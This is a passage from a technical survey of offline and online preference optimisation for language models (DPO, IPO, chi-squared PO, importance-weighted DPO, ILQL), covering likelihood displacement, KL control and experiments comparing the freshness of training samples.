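This loss uses only the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to stored responses, so training needs no sampling and no separate reward model.

The policy defines an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, one can write any reward function this way after adding a term that depends only on the prompt. This term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

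Gradient descent on the loss moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big(\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big).$$

The second factor raises the log-probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The first factor is the probability, under the implicit reward, that the loser is preferred to the winner, so pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

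The weight starts at one half for every pair and shrinks slowly. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's reduces it only to 0.47. A predicted preference of 73%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1, requires the ratio of the two probabilities to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Spread over 200 tokens, this is a change of about 5% per token.

DPO treats a response as a single action. Its loss contains only the log-probabilities of whole responses, so credit assignment within a response is as coarse as in RLOO. (The log-ratios of a trained DPO model can still serve as rewards for single tokens.)

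The derivation also assumes that the stored responses came from the reference model, but developers often use public datasets of responses from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the preferred responses, which reduces the mismatch.

### IPO and the problem of certain preferences

The DPO loss falls whenever $\Delta$ grows, however large it already is. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) show that the KL penalty therefore has no effect when one response always beats another. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit the data only with an infinite reward gap, so the optimal policy gives the losing response zero probability at any value of $\beta$.

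Small samples of preferences are often unanimous, even though the preferences of the whole population seldom are. If 80% of people prefer a response, three labellers will all prefer it about half the time, and a single labeller always produces a unanimous result. Ordinary RLHF is less affected because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO loses that protection because it removes the reward model.

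Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity that both methods maximise. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, minus the KL penalty. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) maximises the win rate itself, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss on stored comparisons is

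$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's target of $1/(2\beta)$ is 5, so the winner's probability relative to the loser's should grow by a factor of $e^5$, or about 150, and then stop growing. (Some papers set the target at $1/\beta$, which only rescales $\beta$.)

When the reference model gives two responses equal probability and one always wins, DPO's optimum gives the winner all the probability at any $\beta$. IPO's gives it 51% at $\beta = 10$, 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 99% at $\beta = 0.1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small softmax policies on three responses, but they ran 18,000 steps on three comparisons and did not test language models. A DPO run on a language model usually makes only a few passes over its data, which limits how far $\Delta$ can grow.

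IPO also doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that IPO's optimum has an explicit formula, while DPO's generally does not.

Because IPO's target is fixed, a perfectly trained policy still favours the loser if the reference model favours it strongly enough, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves. With a target of 5 and a reference model that makes the loser $e^8$ times as likely as the winner, the trained policy still makes it $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely. Any penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point has this side effect, not just IPO's.

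Two other popular methods are Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO) and SimPO. KTO does not need paired responses, only a set of good responses and a set of bad ones, with a different loss function for each, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes. This difference is based on prospect theory, a psychological account of choice in which losses weigh more than equal gains. SimPO does not need a reference model. It compares the responses' average log-probabilities per token and trains the model so that the preferred response's average exceeds the other's by a fixed margin. This saves memory, but the loss function then has no term that involves the starting model.

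### How a preferred response can lose probability

DPO and IPO both constrain the difference $\Delta$ between two log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that neither method controls the probability of either response on its own. If both responses become ten times less likely, $\Delta$ and the loss stay the same. The loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, if the other response's probability falls by a larger factor.

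If each response had its own adjustable number, an update on a single pair would always raise the winner's probability. In a real network, responses share parameters, so the update can lower it. Suppose a model must say whether it agrees with a statement, and one internal number measures agreement. Raising that number by 1 raises the logit of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1, and lowers that of the more emphatic "Never" by 2. A labeller prefers "No" to "Never". Training can favour "No" over "Never" only by raising this number, and $\Delta$ then equals the amount of the rise.

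| Rise in the internal number | No (preferred) | Never | Yes | DPO loss, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

The loss falls at every step while the model goes from disagreeing to agreeing. Probability moves to "Yes", a response no labeller saw. With $\beta = 1$, IPO would stop once the log-ratio margin between the preferred and rejected responses had risen by 0.5, before much harm was done. But at $\beta = 0.1$ its target is 5, and "Yes" ends up with more than 99% of the probability.

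Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found this in real language models and named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They first trained each model to give the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table gives the preferred answer's probability before DPO and after its largest fall, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preference | Before | After | Other answers that gained |
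|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

Displacement is harmless when the probability goes to something equally good. Training Llama to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but raised the probability of variants such as lower-case "yes". Displacement was dangerous when the preferred and rejected answers meant nearly the same thing. Earlier papers had attributed it to limited model capacity, interactions between training examples or the initial supervised training. Razin and colleagues saw it even when training on a single example. They also saw it when they skipped the supervised stage or replaced DPO with IPO.

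The explanation generalises the toy example. A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and compares it with a vector for each token. DPO moves the hidden embedding towards the winner's token vector and away from the loser's, so it moves in the direction of the difference between them. If the two token vectors are similar, that difference lacks most of their shared meaning and may point towards an unrelated or opposite word.

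For longer responses, they derive a score that predicts displacement. Let $H(y)$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings along a response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) of a pair is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H(y_w), H(y_l) \rangle - \lVert H(y_w) \rVert^2.$$

A higher score means the network represents the two responses more alike. On UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the team trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall. In high-scoring pairs, the rejected response was often longer than the preferred one, because a longer response adds more terms to the first part of the score.

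In the most worrying experiment, researchers used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. They sampled two responses to each request from the model being trained and had another model label which were refusals. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. DPO reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%, even though nothing in the training rewarded compliance. Sampling the data from the initial model did not prevent this, since the policy moved away from that data once training began.

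Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores (after adjusting for length) prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term that rewards imitating the winner also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did. Filtering worked when keeping up to 15% of the pairs, which still discards most of the dataset. DPO also behaved well on a different set of human-labelled comparisons between responses from many models. These results are a reason to avoid training on pairs of near-identical refusals, but they don't imply that every DPO run does harm. As Razin and colleagues acknowledge, DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement is probably harmless in many of those runs.

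### Where the KL control stops

The likelihood of "Yes" could rise unchecked because no comparison included it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a minimal example. A reference model gives three responses equal probability, but the dataset compares only the first two. Suppose the loss is lowest when the first response is three times as likely as the second. Policies with probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) both reach this minimum, but their KL divergences from the reference model are 0.15 and 0.91, respectively.

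An online method's penalty would reflect the difference, because it is averaged over the policy's own responses, 96% of which would be the third one. DPO measures divergence only at the stored responses. This is why the proof that IPO has a single optimum requires data that cover every response the reference model can give. A language model's dataset has a handful of responses per prompt, so the network's generalisation, a small learning rate or early stopping must keep the probabilities of the other responses close to the reference model's.

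Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, show how the control weakens during training. Near the starting point, where $\Delta$ is small,

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta\Delta}{2} + \frac{\beta^2\Delta^2}{8}.$$

The middle term rewards the policy for separating winner from loser, and the last term restrains it. If the pairs came from the current policy, the last term's gradient would on average be proportional to the KL penalty's gradient. With stored pairs, this holds only while the policy is close to the reference model. In an example with four responses, the two gradients nearly agreed when $\beta$ was large but could point in partly opposite directions when $\beta$ was small.

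It is safer to conclude that, on stored data, the last term does nothing to resist a shared fall in the responses' probabilities than to conclude, as Nguyen and colleagues do, that it pushes down winners and losers alike. One part of its gradient does push both down, but another part cancels that push exactly when all the stored responses have fallen by the same factor.

The most direct remedy is to sample new pairs from the policy, as online DPO does. *The Importance of Online Data* proves that offline methods need data with broader coverage than methods that sample from the policy do. The other remedies keep the data fixed and change the loss.

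### Pessimism: charging more for unfamiliar responses

A pessimistic method assumes that a response may be bad if the data contain little evidence about it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to enforce this pessimism. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum can make a response up to 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which is, up to constants, the average of the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses. This ratio grows in direct proportion to a response's probability, much faster than the logarithm in the KL divergence, so the added penalty lowers the limit to roughly $1 + 1/\beta$, or 11 times.

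Chi-squared preference optimisation ($\chi$PO) makes one main change to DPO. It replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z + \log z$, where $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a response. It also caps the resulting difference between the winning and losing responses.

A small example from the paper shows the effect. A prompt has four possible responses, A, B, C and D, but the dataset contains only A and D. The learner is given that A is worth 0.5, D is worth 0, and one of B and C is worth 1. The data don't show which, and the learner guesses C, but the answer is B.

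| | A | B | C | D | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |
| True reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| $\chi$PO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.36 |

Both methods use the same wrong estimate. DPO puts nearly all its probability on C, and both responses in its data lose probability, another case of likelihood displacement. $\chi$PO moves most of its probability to A, which the data support. A larger $\beta$ would restrain DPO too, but it would also limit the policy's gains where the estimate is right. Huang and colleagues prove that in a version of this problem no choice of $\beta$ balances these two effects well for DPO. Adding a supervised term to DPO also fails there, although it helped in Razin and colleagues' refusal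 experiment.

$\chi$PO uses chi-squared divergence because it bounds how much the error in a reward estimate can grow between the reference model's responses and another policy's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this guarantees that $\chi$PO competes with any policy $\pi$ that the data cover well. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of that policy's reward takes a number of comparisons proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's responses. The number DPO needs depends instead on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The guarantee for $\chi$PO also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

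In a test on human preferences, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the table gives win rates in per cent.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | $\chi$PO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
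| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With one pass over the data at the usual $\beta$ of 0.05, $\chi$PO and DPO perform almost equally well. $\chi$PO's advantage is that a poor setting harms its performance much less. Comparing the two at the same $\beta$ somewhat favours $\chi$PO, because it adds a second penalty to DPO's and so restrains the policy more.

Offline methods depend on their data whatever loss function they use. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) extends the theory of $\chi$PO to corrupted labels and reduces the error term due to corruption from the square root of the corrupted fraction to the fraction itself. If 1% of labels are bad, this term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The bound still multiplies this term by a measure of how well the data cover the best policy.

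### Importance weights for stored pairs

Nguyen and colleagues keep DPO's loss but multiply each pair's contribution by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)},$$

up to a cap. Without the cap, and if the reference model covers everything the policy writes, the weighted average over stored pairs equals the average over pairs from the current policy. The cap is necessary because ratios for whole responses vary so much.

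In the "No" and "Never" example, the weight falls from 1 to 0.25 after the first step in the table and to 0.01 after the second. The pair loses its influence as the policy stops producing either response. Nguyen and colleagues observe that this works like early stopping. But importance weighting cannot bring the probability of "Yes" back down, because no stored pair contains "Yes".

The experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama models. On Reddit summaries, with another reward model in place of human judges and a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.01$), most of the offline methods tested peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, but IS-DPO, the importance-weighted version, did not. The results on dialogue and general instructions were closer. The first column below shows the percentage of comparisons won against the preferred responses in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, as judged by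 GPT-4. The other two columns show results on general chat benchmarks.

| Method | Helpful and Harmless | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 | 5.81 | 5.39 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 66.5 | 5.77 | 5.29 |
| $\chi$PO | 67.2 | 6.85 | 5.09 |
| IS-DPO | 74.0 | 6.33 | 5.44 |

IS-DPO beats DPO on all three benchmarks, but by small margins. $\chi$PO is better than DPO on one and worse on the other two. So neither remedy changes response quality much at ordinary settings. They are most useful when developers want to train for longer or with a weaker penalty, or cannot search for a good stopping point.

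### The older line: learning the value of each token

Researchers trained dialogue models offline before DPO, but with different tools. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, used a fixed set of conversations between people and chatbots. They took rewards from the users' behaviour, such as the sentiment of their replies and the length of the conversation. Their method was a form of Q-learning, which estimates the total reward that will follow each possible next token:

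$$Q(s_t, y_t) \approx r_t + \gamma \max_{y'} Q(s_{t+1}, y').$$

The maximum on the right causes another coverage problem. It is taken over about 20,000 possible tokens, most of which never followed that text in the data, so it tends to select tokens whose values are overestimated. The error then carries into the next estimate. Jaques and colleagues countered this with a KL penalty towards a pretrained language model and with deliberately low estimates of uncertain values, so offline dialogue training used pessimism well before $\chi$PO.

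Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), from Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), estimates the value of a good next token from tokens that occur in the data, instead of taking a maximum over all possible next tokens. When generating text, it raises or lowers each token's probability under a supervised model according to the token's estimated advantage.

DPO probably displaced offline Q-learning methods such as ILQL for several practical reasons. Q-learning estimates each token's value from other estimates, which makes training delicate, whereas DPO has a fixed target and trains much like a classifier. ILQL also needs additional value networks during both training and generation, while DPO produces an ordinary language model. The most important reason is probably that the data changed. Q-learning needs numerical rewards, but each example in the usual RLHF dataset is a comparison between two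 complete responses, which DPO can use directly.

Unlike DPO, the older methods can combine a good opening from one dialogue with a good ending from another, and can credit a question for the useful answer it draws from the user several turns later. They do this by estimating values partway through a conversation.

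## Do online methods beat offline ones on the same preference data?

DPO trains without sampling and without a separate reward model, so it takes much less compute than PPO. It is harder to judge how much quality is lost, because replacing PPO with DPO changes both the loss function and the source of the responses. For instance, RLOO beat DPO in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, but either difference could have been the reason. The most informative experiments use the same starting model and labelled comparisons for both methods and vary only the source of the responses.

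### PPO against DPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), Xu and colleagues compared PPO, DPO and an iterative form of DPO on two sets of human preferences, one about safety, and on programming problems with tests. PPO did better than DPO overall. DPO did poorly when the stored responses were unlike those of the starting model, while PPO and iterative DPO, which both sample new responses, did better. The programming results are weaker evidence about human preferences, because PPO could have every new response tested, which gave it true feedback that stored pairs don't contain.

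*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues, compared the two methods on the same labelled data. Both started from Tulu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and used five preference datasets of up to 60,908 comparisons. DPO trained on the comparisons directly. PPO sampled responses to the same prompts and scored them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks grouped into six categories. The starting model scored 56.8.

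| Preference data | Source of the preferences | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Helpful and Harmless | People | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | Language models | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO leads on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of data matters far more, since PPO's scores differ by 6.3 points between the best and worst datasets. A co-author likewise writes in Interconnects' *rlhf roundup 2024* (2024) that variants of an algorithm normally differ less in performance than popular datasets do.

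The average difference is small, but PPO was 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 at safety, and 2.5 points worse at truthfulness. Scores on some of the benchmarks, such as tests of factual knowledge, hardly change with preference training, which pulls the average difference towards zero. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares open-ended responses, PPO's lead averaged 3.4 points. The paper says in passing that DPO did better than PPO on Llama 3, but in its own results DPO scored lower, at 64.1 against 64.9 or 65.8 for PPO, depending on the size of the reward model.

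PPO can also learn from prompts that nobody has labelled. Ivison and colleagues raised accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics, from 46% to 62% by using prompts from its training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. This worked only with a strong reward model. With the 13-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, mathematics prompts gave worse results than UltraFeedback's own prompts.

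### The same loss with different samples

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the difference in loss functions by using IPO for both methods. Their set-up follows Leo Gao's over-optimisation experiments. They relabelled the whole dataset with an 11-billion-parameter "gold" preference model, trained on human comparisons, and treated its judgements as the truth.

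The offline run applied the IPO loss to the relabelled comparisons. The online run first trained a 770-million-parameter preference model on those same comparisons. It then repeatedly sampled two responses from the policy, used the preference model to pick the better one, and applied the same loss. Both policies also had 770 million parameters and began from the same fine-tuned model.

An online win would be unsurprising in most reinforcement learning, because each new action brings new information from the environment. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, however, the online policy learned only from a model trained on the labels that the offline policy used directly. They also tuned the online method less, using one configuration for it but trying several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline one. They did not equalise computation, though, and the online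 runs used more.

The team used the gold model to measure each policy's win rate against a strong fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts, and plotted it against the KL divergence from the starting model. The datasets covered summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. On all four, the win rate rose and then fell as the divergence grew, the usual sign of over-optimisation. The online policies generally had a higher win rate at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset. The difference was clear on summarisation and helpfulness and smaller on the other two.

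Using the same loss does not quite mean having the same target. If $\mu$ is the distribution that the training responses come from, and $p(y \succ \mu)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats a response drawn from it, IPO's optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{p(y \succ \mu)/\beta}.$$

The comparison distribution $\mu$ is fixed in offline training, but online it is the current policy. As that policy improves, a response must be better to achieve the same win rate. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* analyses this dependence on $\mu$ for IPO and derives similar but weaker results for DPO.

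### Five explanations put to the test

One possible explanation for the gap is that online training covers more varied responses. To test this, Tang's team saved every pair from an online run and used the pairs as an offline dataset. Training on them in their original order reproduces the online run. When the order was random, the policy trained on the same responses and labels but did little better than with the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena, where it came close to the online result. Shuffling hurt performance only when it went beyond a small amount. Responses therefore seem to help most when they come from a policy close to the one being trained, which fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that online DPO tolerates moderately stale samples.

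Offline training might also do worse because the stored responses are bad. To test this, the team generated new pairs with the final online policy, which had a high win rate, and labelled them with the gold model. Offline training on these better responses barely improved on the starting model. According to the formula above, the trained policy should improve on the policy that generated the data. But the formula assumes that the data could contain any response, and a finite set of similar responses covers only a small part of that range.

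A third explanation is that offline training produces policies that are poor at identifying the preferred response in a pair. A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also be used to classify response pairs, and the offline policies reached at most about 70% accuracy on their training data, compared with 70–90% for the separate preference models. But among the offline policies, more accurate classifiers did not write better responses, and the online policies wrote the best responses even though they classified pairs from the dataset no better than chance. Likelihood displacement may be part of the reason. The dataset's preferred responses lost probability over time in all the runs, most sharply in the offline ones.

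The fourth test replaced IPO with plain imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training still beat offline training on two of three datasets, but on Chatbot Arena the offline policy did at least as well. With this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, probably because imitating a good response helps at any point in training, while making a bad response less likely helps little if the policy isn't writing anything like it at the time.

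Finally, the team trained policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters. On two of three tasks, larger policies learned much more from the shuffled online data, but ordinary offline training caught up more slowly. The preference model stayed at 770 million parameters, which may have limited the larger online policies.

What did help was data close to the starting policy. The team compared pairs from different sources, all labelled by the gold model:

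| Source of the two responses | Offline result |
|---|---|
| Original dataset, on which the starting model was fine-tuned | Among the best |
| Starting model and an online policy after 800 updates | Among the best |
| Online policies after 800 and 4,000 updates | Worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 updates, for both | Worse |

The two responses in each pair differ clearly in quality in the third row, and the fourth row has the best responses, but neither advantage made up for the responses' distance from the policy being trained. Sampling at least one response of each pair from the starting model gives an offline run something like the first stage of an online one.

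### A language model as the judge

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran online DPO using a language model instead of a reward model to pick the better response in each pair. They gave this judge instructions on how to choose, showed it each pair in both orders, and averaged the two verdicts to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The policy was the smallest version of Google's PaLM 2 (XS), and the judge was a large one (L).

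Human raters compared the results with those from models trained offline with the same loss on stored human preferences. The table gives percentages and includes SLiC, an offline method that stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses once it reaches a set margin.

| Loss and task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, summaries | 63.7 | 28.6 | 7.7 |
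| DPO, helpfulness | 58.6 | 21.2 | 20.2 |
| DPO, harmlessness | 60.3 | 35.9 | 3.8 |
| IPO, summaries | 64.8 | 31.5 | 3.7 |
| SLiC, summaries | 71.4 | 27.0 | 1.6 |

These margins are much larger than PPO's lead in the benchmarks above, but the feedback also differed. The offline policies learned from people's choices between stored responses, while the online ones learned from a much larger model's preferences. Offline DPO began to overfit after about 3,500 steps, and online DPO overtook it at about 4,000. At 128 pairs per step, the larger model had labelled about 512,000 pairs by then.

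On summaries, whether online DPO beat offline DPO depended on the size of the judge. With Gemini Pro as the evaluator, online DPO won 82% of comparisons with the large judge, 47% with a small one (S) and 36% with one the size of the policy (XS). Human raters scored the two policies in the XS comparison almost equally, at 3.41 and 3.46 out of 5. In a separate test on helpfulness with a larger policy, online DPO won 59% of comparisons even with the XS judge. Fresh samples can therefore make up for a weaker judge on some tasks but not others.

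The online policies also wrote longer responses, which raters tend to like. When Guo and colleagues grouped the summaries by length, those from online DPO still had higher quality scores than the other summaries of similar length.

### How often do the samples need refreshing?

Iterative DPO is a middle way between using a fixed dataset and drawing new samples for every update. In each cycle, the model generates new samples and a reward model labels them. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong et al., 2024) provides a complete recipe of this kind using open datasets.

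In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO, varying only how many updates passed before the program generating responses received the latest weights. They call the settings between every update (online) and never (offline) "semi-online". In the offline runs, the starting model wrote all the responses in advance, and the same judge labelled them as in the online runs. The stored data was therefore as close to the starting policy as possible, so the comparison isolates the value of refreshing the data.

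For mathematics, a program checked the answers. For chat, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained to predict preferences scored the responses, and the prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Chat results were measured on two benchmarks, AlpacaEval (adjusted for response length) and Arena-Hard, each with both an older GPT-4 model and GPT-4o as evaluators.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
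|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| DPO, offline | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – | – | – |
| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, every update | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

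Offline DPO achieved more than half of online DPO's gain on mathematics, but only about a quarter on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the evaluator. Occasional refreshes recovered most of the remaining gain. On mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. On chat, refreshing every 5 or 10 updates nearly matched fully online training on most measures, but refreshing every 100 made training unstable.

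The number of prompts may explain part of this difference. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, which took 32 updates to cover. At an interval of 100, the policy would have gone through all of them about three times between refreshes. The mathematics dataset had over 250,000 problems. An interval that is safe on one task may therefore not be safe on another. The learning rate also matters, as it does for asynchronous GRPO.

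In some runs, the team also updated the reference model each time they refreshed the samples, which an offline run can't do. So part of the gap may come from a weaker constraint to stay close to the starting model. On mathematics, keeping the reference model fixed made online DPO more likely to collapse into very short responses.

The chat scores also need some caution. Responses grew longer during online training because the reward model tended to score longer responses higher, so the team chose checkpoints by a length-adjusted reward. Online training on chat alone cut the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on both kinds of prompt avoided this loss and scored 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o.

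### Later evidence for and against

Results from 2026 mostly agree, though few come from controlled tests on language models. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video search service that retrains its query-writing model every week. Fully online GRPO was too slow for that schedule, so the service's developers build a set of preference pairs once per phase and train on it for one pass. They say their experience is consistent with semi-online training closing most of the gap between offline and fully online training, but they ran no fully online version for comparison.

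*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compared online and offline DPO for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Online DPO had a higher win rate against the original model on all five measures, by 3 to 19 points. For plain imitation, the offline method did better because the stored images were better than those the model produced during training. The Chatbot Arena result in Tang's imitation test may have a similar cause.

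Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, compared GRPO and DPO using the same estimates of user preference. Their models turn a request such as "make it warmer" into two loudspeaker settings. From about 90,000 user judgements, the team estimated how likely people were to accept each setting, and used these estimates both as GRPO's reward and to build DPO's pairs. With a weak KL penalty, models trained with offline DPO began to produce output that was not a valid pair of numbers. Models trained with GRPO kept producing valid pairs even without a KL penalty, although the smaller of the two models needed about eight responses per prompt to do so reliably. The team's explanation is that GRPO received a reward of −1 for any malformed output as soon as the policy produced it. DPO's rejected responses could include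 malformed output only from the starting model, so they did not cover new kinds of error that appeared during training. The best results came from GRPO followed by DPO on pairs sampled mainly from the GRPO-trained policy.

Other papers defend offline training or describe limits to the advantage of fresh samples. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents offline because online runs are expensive for tasks with many steps, but its roughly 21,000 pairs come from the fine-tuned model's own attempts. The model tried each task several times, and the developers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which is the kind of data that worked best in Tang's experiments. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) likewise describes generating one batch of the policy's own responses before DPO and mixing it with existing data, which avoids calling a judge throughout training.

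Fresh samples can even hurt if the model that judges them becomes less reliable as the policy changes. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses a small model to label data for a larger one, giving more weight to its more confident labels. This worked well offline, but the paper warns that it may do worse in online DPO unless developers keep updating the reward model. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?* (2025) finds that the most useful kind of pairs changes as alignment proceeds, so a model's own responses are not the best data at every stage. Preference distillation aims to close the gap between offline and iterative alignment without new samples, by training the policy to match a preference model's scores on stored pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment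 via Preference Distillation* (2026) tests it against three rounds of iterative DPO.

### Does the loss or the source of samples matter more?

Lanchantin and colleagues compared online and offline training directly on one model. Averaged over the four chat measures, online DPO scored 64.1, GRPO 60.9 and offline DPO 42.3. Changing the loss therefore made a difference of about 3 points, while changing the source of the samples made a difference of about 22. On Math500, the differences were 0.6 and 5.0 points. In Guo's experiments, three different losses also improved greatly when they moved online, but the judge changed as well.

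PPO led DPO by only 0.7 points in Ivison's experiments partly because many of the benchmarks measure knowledge and skills that preference training barely affects. In Lanchantin's chat experiments, by contrast, a reward model trained to predict preferences guided the policy, and the judge models that evaluated it may favour similar responses. This probably makes the gap look larger than people would find it. The size of the online advantage therefore depends on the use, and appears to be large for open-ended chat and small for broad tests of ability.

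How much the source of the responses matters still depends partly on the loss. Imitation can make better use of old samples than IPO can, and online DPO tolerated more staleness than PPO. A developer who has a reliable reward model but can't run fully online training could label pairs of the policy's own responses with the reward model, then refresh the pairs every five or ten updates. If the only judge available is weak, a good set of stored human comparisons may be better, provided that training stops before the policy overfits.

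## Why would sampling help if it adds no new human judgements?

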